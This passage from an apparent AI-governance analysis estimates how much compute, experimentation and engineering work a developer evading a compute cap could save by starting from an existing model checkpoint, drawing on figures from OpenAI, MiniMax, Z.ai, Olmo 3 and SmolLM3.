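The difference in computing power is harder to close. Davidson's developer has 10^27 FLOP a day, which would take nearly 30 million of the example's chips. A hidden project with far less compute would struggle both to find better methods and to train with them. As Tadepalli points out, researchers who lack compute can't find out which of their ideas work. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* also reports that small developers have gained far less from new algorithms than large developers have.

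A cap might slow such a project less than this suggests. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises the possibility that researchers under a long compute limit would find algorithms suited to small runs, as some academic laboratories already do. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined the compute used to develop 36 pretraining innovations found in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and concluded that caps alone would probably not slow innovation dramatically.

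### Experiments and final runs

The example also leaves out experiments, which usually take more compute than the final training run, the one that produces the released model. Denain and Wu compared the estimated cost of final runs with three companies' total spending on R&D compute.

| Company | Spending on research and development computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
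| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released. The two Chinese companies disclosed their totals when they went public. For OpenAI, Epoch AI relied on press reports of documents shown to investors, which included projections for the last quarter of the year. It also had to guess how OpenAI spread its research costs over time. These are shares of spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so their share of FLOP is probably lower.

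Morrison and colleagues had direct measurements for the Olmo 3 family. Excluding the generation of synthetic data, development took 6.85 million of the family's 8.34 million GPU-hours, or 82%. Development's share was 68.5% in pretraining, or 2.2 GPU-hours of experiments for every GPU-hour of the final run. In every stage of post-training it was above 91%, or at least ten GPU-hours for every one in the final run.

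If a violator had to repeat experiments at these rates, they would add another 190 days to the 88 days of pretraining and about 44 days to the 4-day upgrade. The upgraded model would then take about 328 days from scratch and 49 from the checkpoint. Including experiments lowers the share of time the checkpoint saves from 95% to 85%, but raises the time saved from 88 days to about 280, because a violator who has the finished base no longer needs the experiments that led to it.

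That is probably close to the upper limit. A violator could copy a published recipe and skip most of the experiments. The Allen Institute, for example, has published Olmo 3's training text, code, logs and intermediate checkpoints. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, since they can learn from the leaders what works. MiniMax did, but Z.ai didn't, and without its video models MiniMax's share would be about 12% too. Three companies are too few to show whether the expectation is right.

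Smaller projects can manage with fewer experiments. *What training a world-class LLM looks like*, which draws on an account by the AI company Hugging Face, reports that experiments and debugging for the small model SmolLM3 took over 160,000 GPU-hours, a little more than half as many as the final run.

A violator who wants a much better model still has to run experiments, even when starting from the old weights. Continued pretraining and post-training each require their own tests of data and settings.

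### Engineering work that a checkpoint replaces

The new owner of a finished base model can skip most of the work that went into pretraining it. The amount of that work a violator would have to do without the model depends on what else they have kept.

| Work | With a finished base model |
|---|---|
| Collecting and cleaning the original training text | Already done |
| Making a tokenizer | Already done |
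| Trial runs for the original pretraining | Already done |
| Keeping a long pretraining run stable | Already done, unless the project continues pretraining |
| Software for running and training the model | Still needed |
| Tasks and checkers for reinforcement learning | Still needed |
| Evaluation | Still needed |

Preparing text for pretraining is a large job. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute assembled about 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text and selected about 6 trillion for pretraining. It wrote new software to remove duplicates at that scale and converted millions of scientific PDFs to plain text. A project that continues pretraining from a checkpoint still needs more text, some of it similar to the original text.

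Inheriting a tokenizer saves little by comparison, because a violator starting from scratch could also reuse an existing one. The Allen Institute reused its previous model's tokenizer, which it had adapted from one of OpenAI's.

A stable long run is worth more, because problems can appear late. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes faulty data loaders, spikes in the loss and a subtle bug in the code that splits a model across chips. Its SmolLM3 team had to restart training after 1 trillion of the planned 11 trillion tokens. Most failed runs use far less compute. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) reports that only 4 of 1,472 failed runs in the development of the speech model Moshi used more than a year of one chip's time.

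Building the software for reinforcement learning is a separate job from building the software for pretraining. The Allen Institute used different code for the two. Ettinger and colleagues report that improvements to the reinforcement-learning code and methods made that training four times as fast. One improvement lets chips begin a new attempt as soon as an old one ends. Without it, according to Morrison and colleagues, over half of the work of generating attempts would have been wasted, because attempts vary so much in length. A violator with the same weights but poor software could therefore need several times as long for the same upgrade.

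The training tasks also have to suit the model. The Allen Institute dropped problems that its model already solved too often, since it would have learned little from them. A stronger checkpoint needs harder problems, and someone has to write or collect them along with a way to check the answers.

Evaluation takes time even when the tests already exist. For the first stage of Olmo 3's post-training, the team tried four learning rates in parallel for 36 hours, then spent about 12 hours testing and merging the results. Ettinger and colleagues write that researchers understand the theory of post-training less well than the theory of pretraining, so they must find good settings by experiment for each new base model. A violator who took someone else's weights would have to run such tests too, unless the original developer's settings had also survived.
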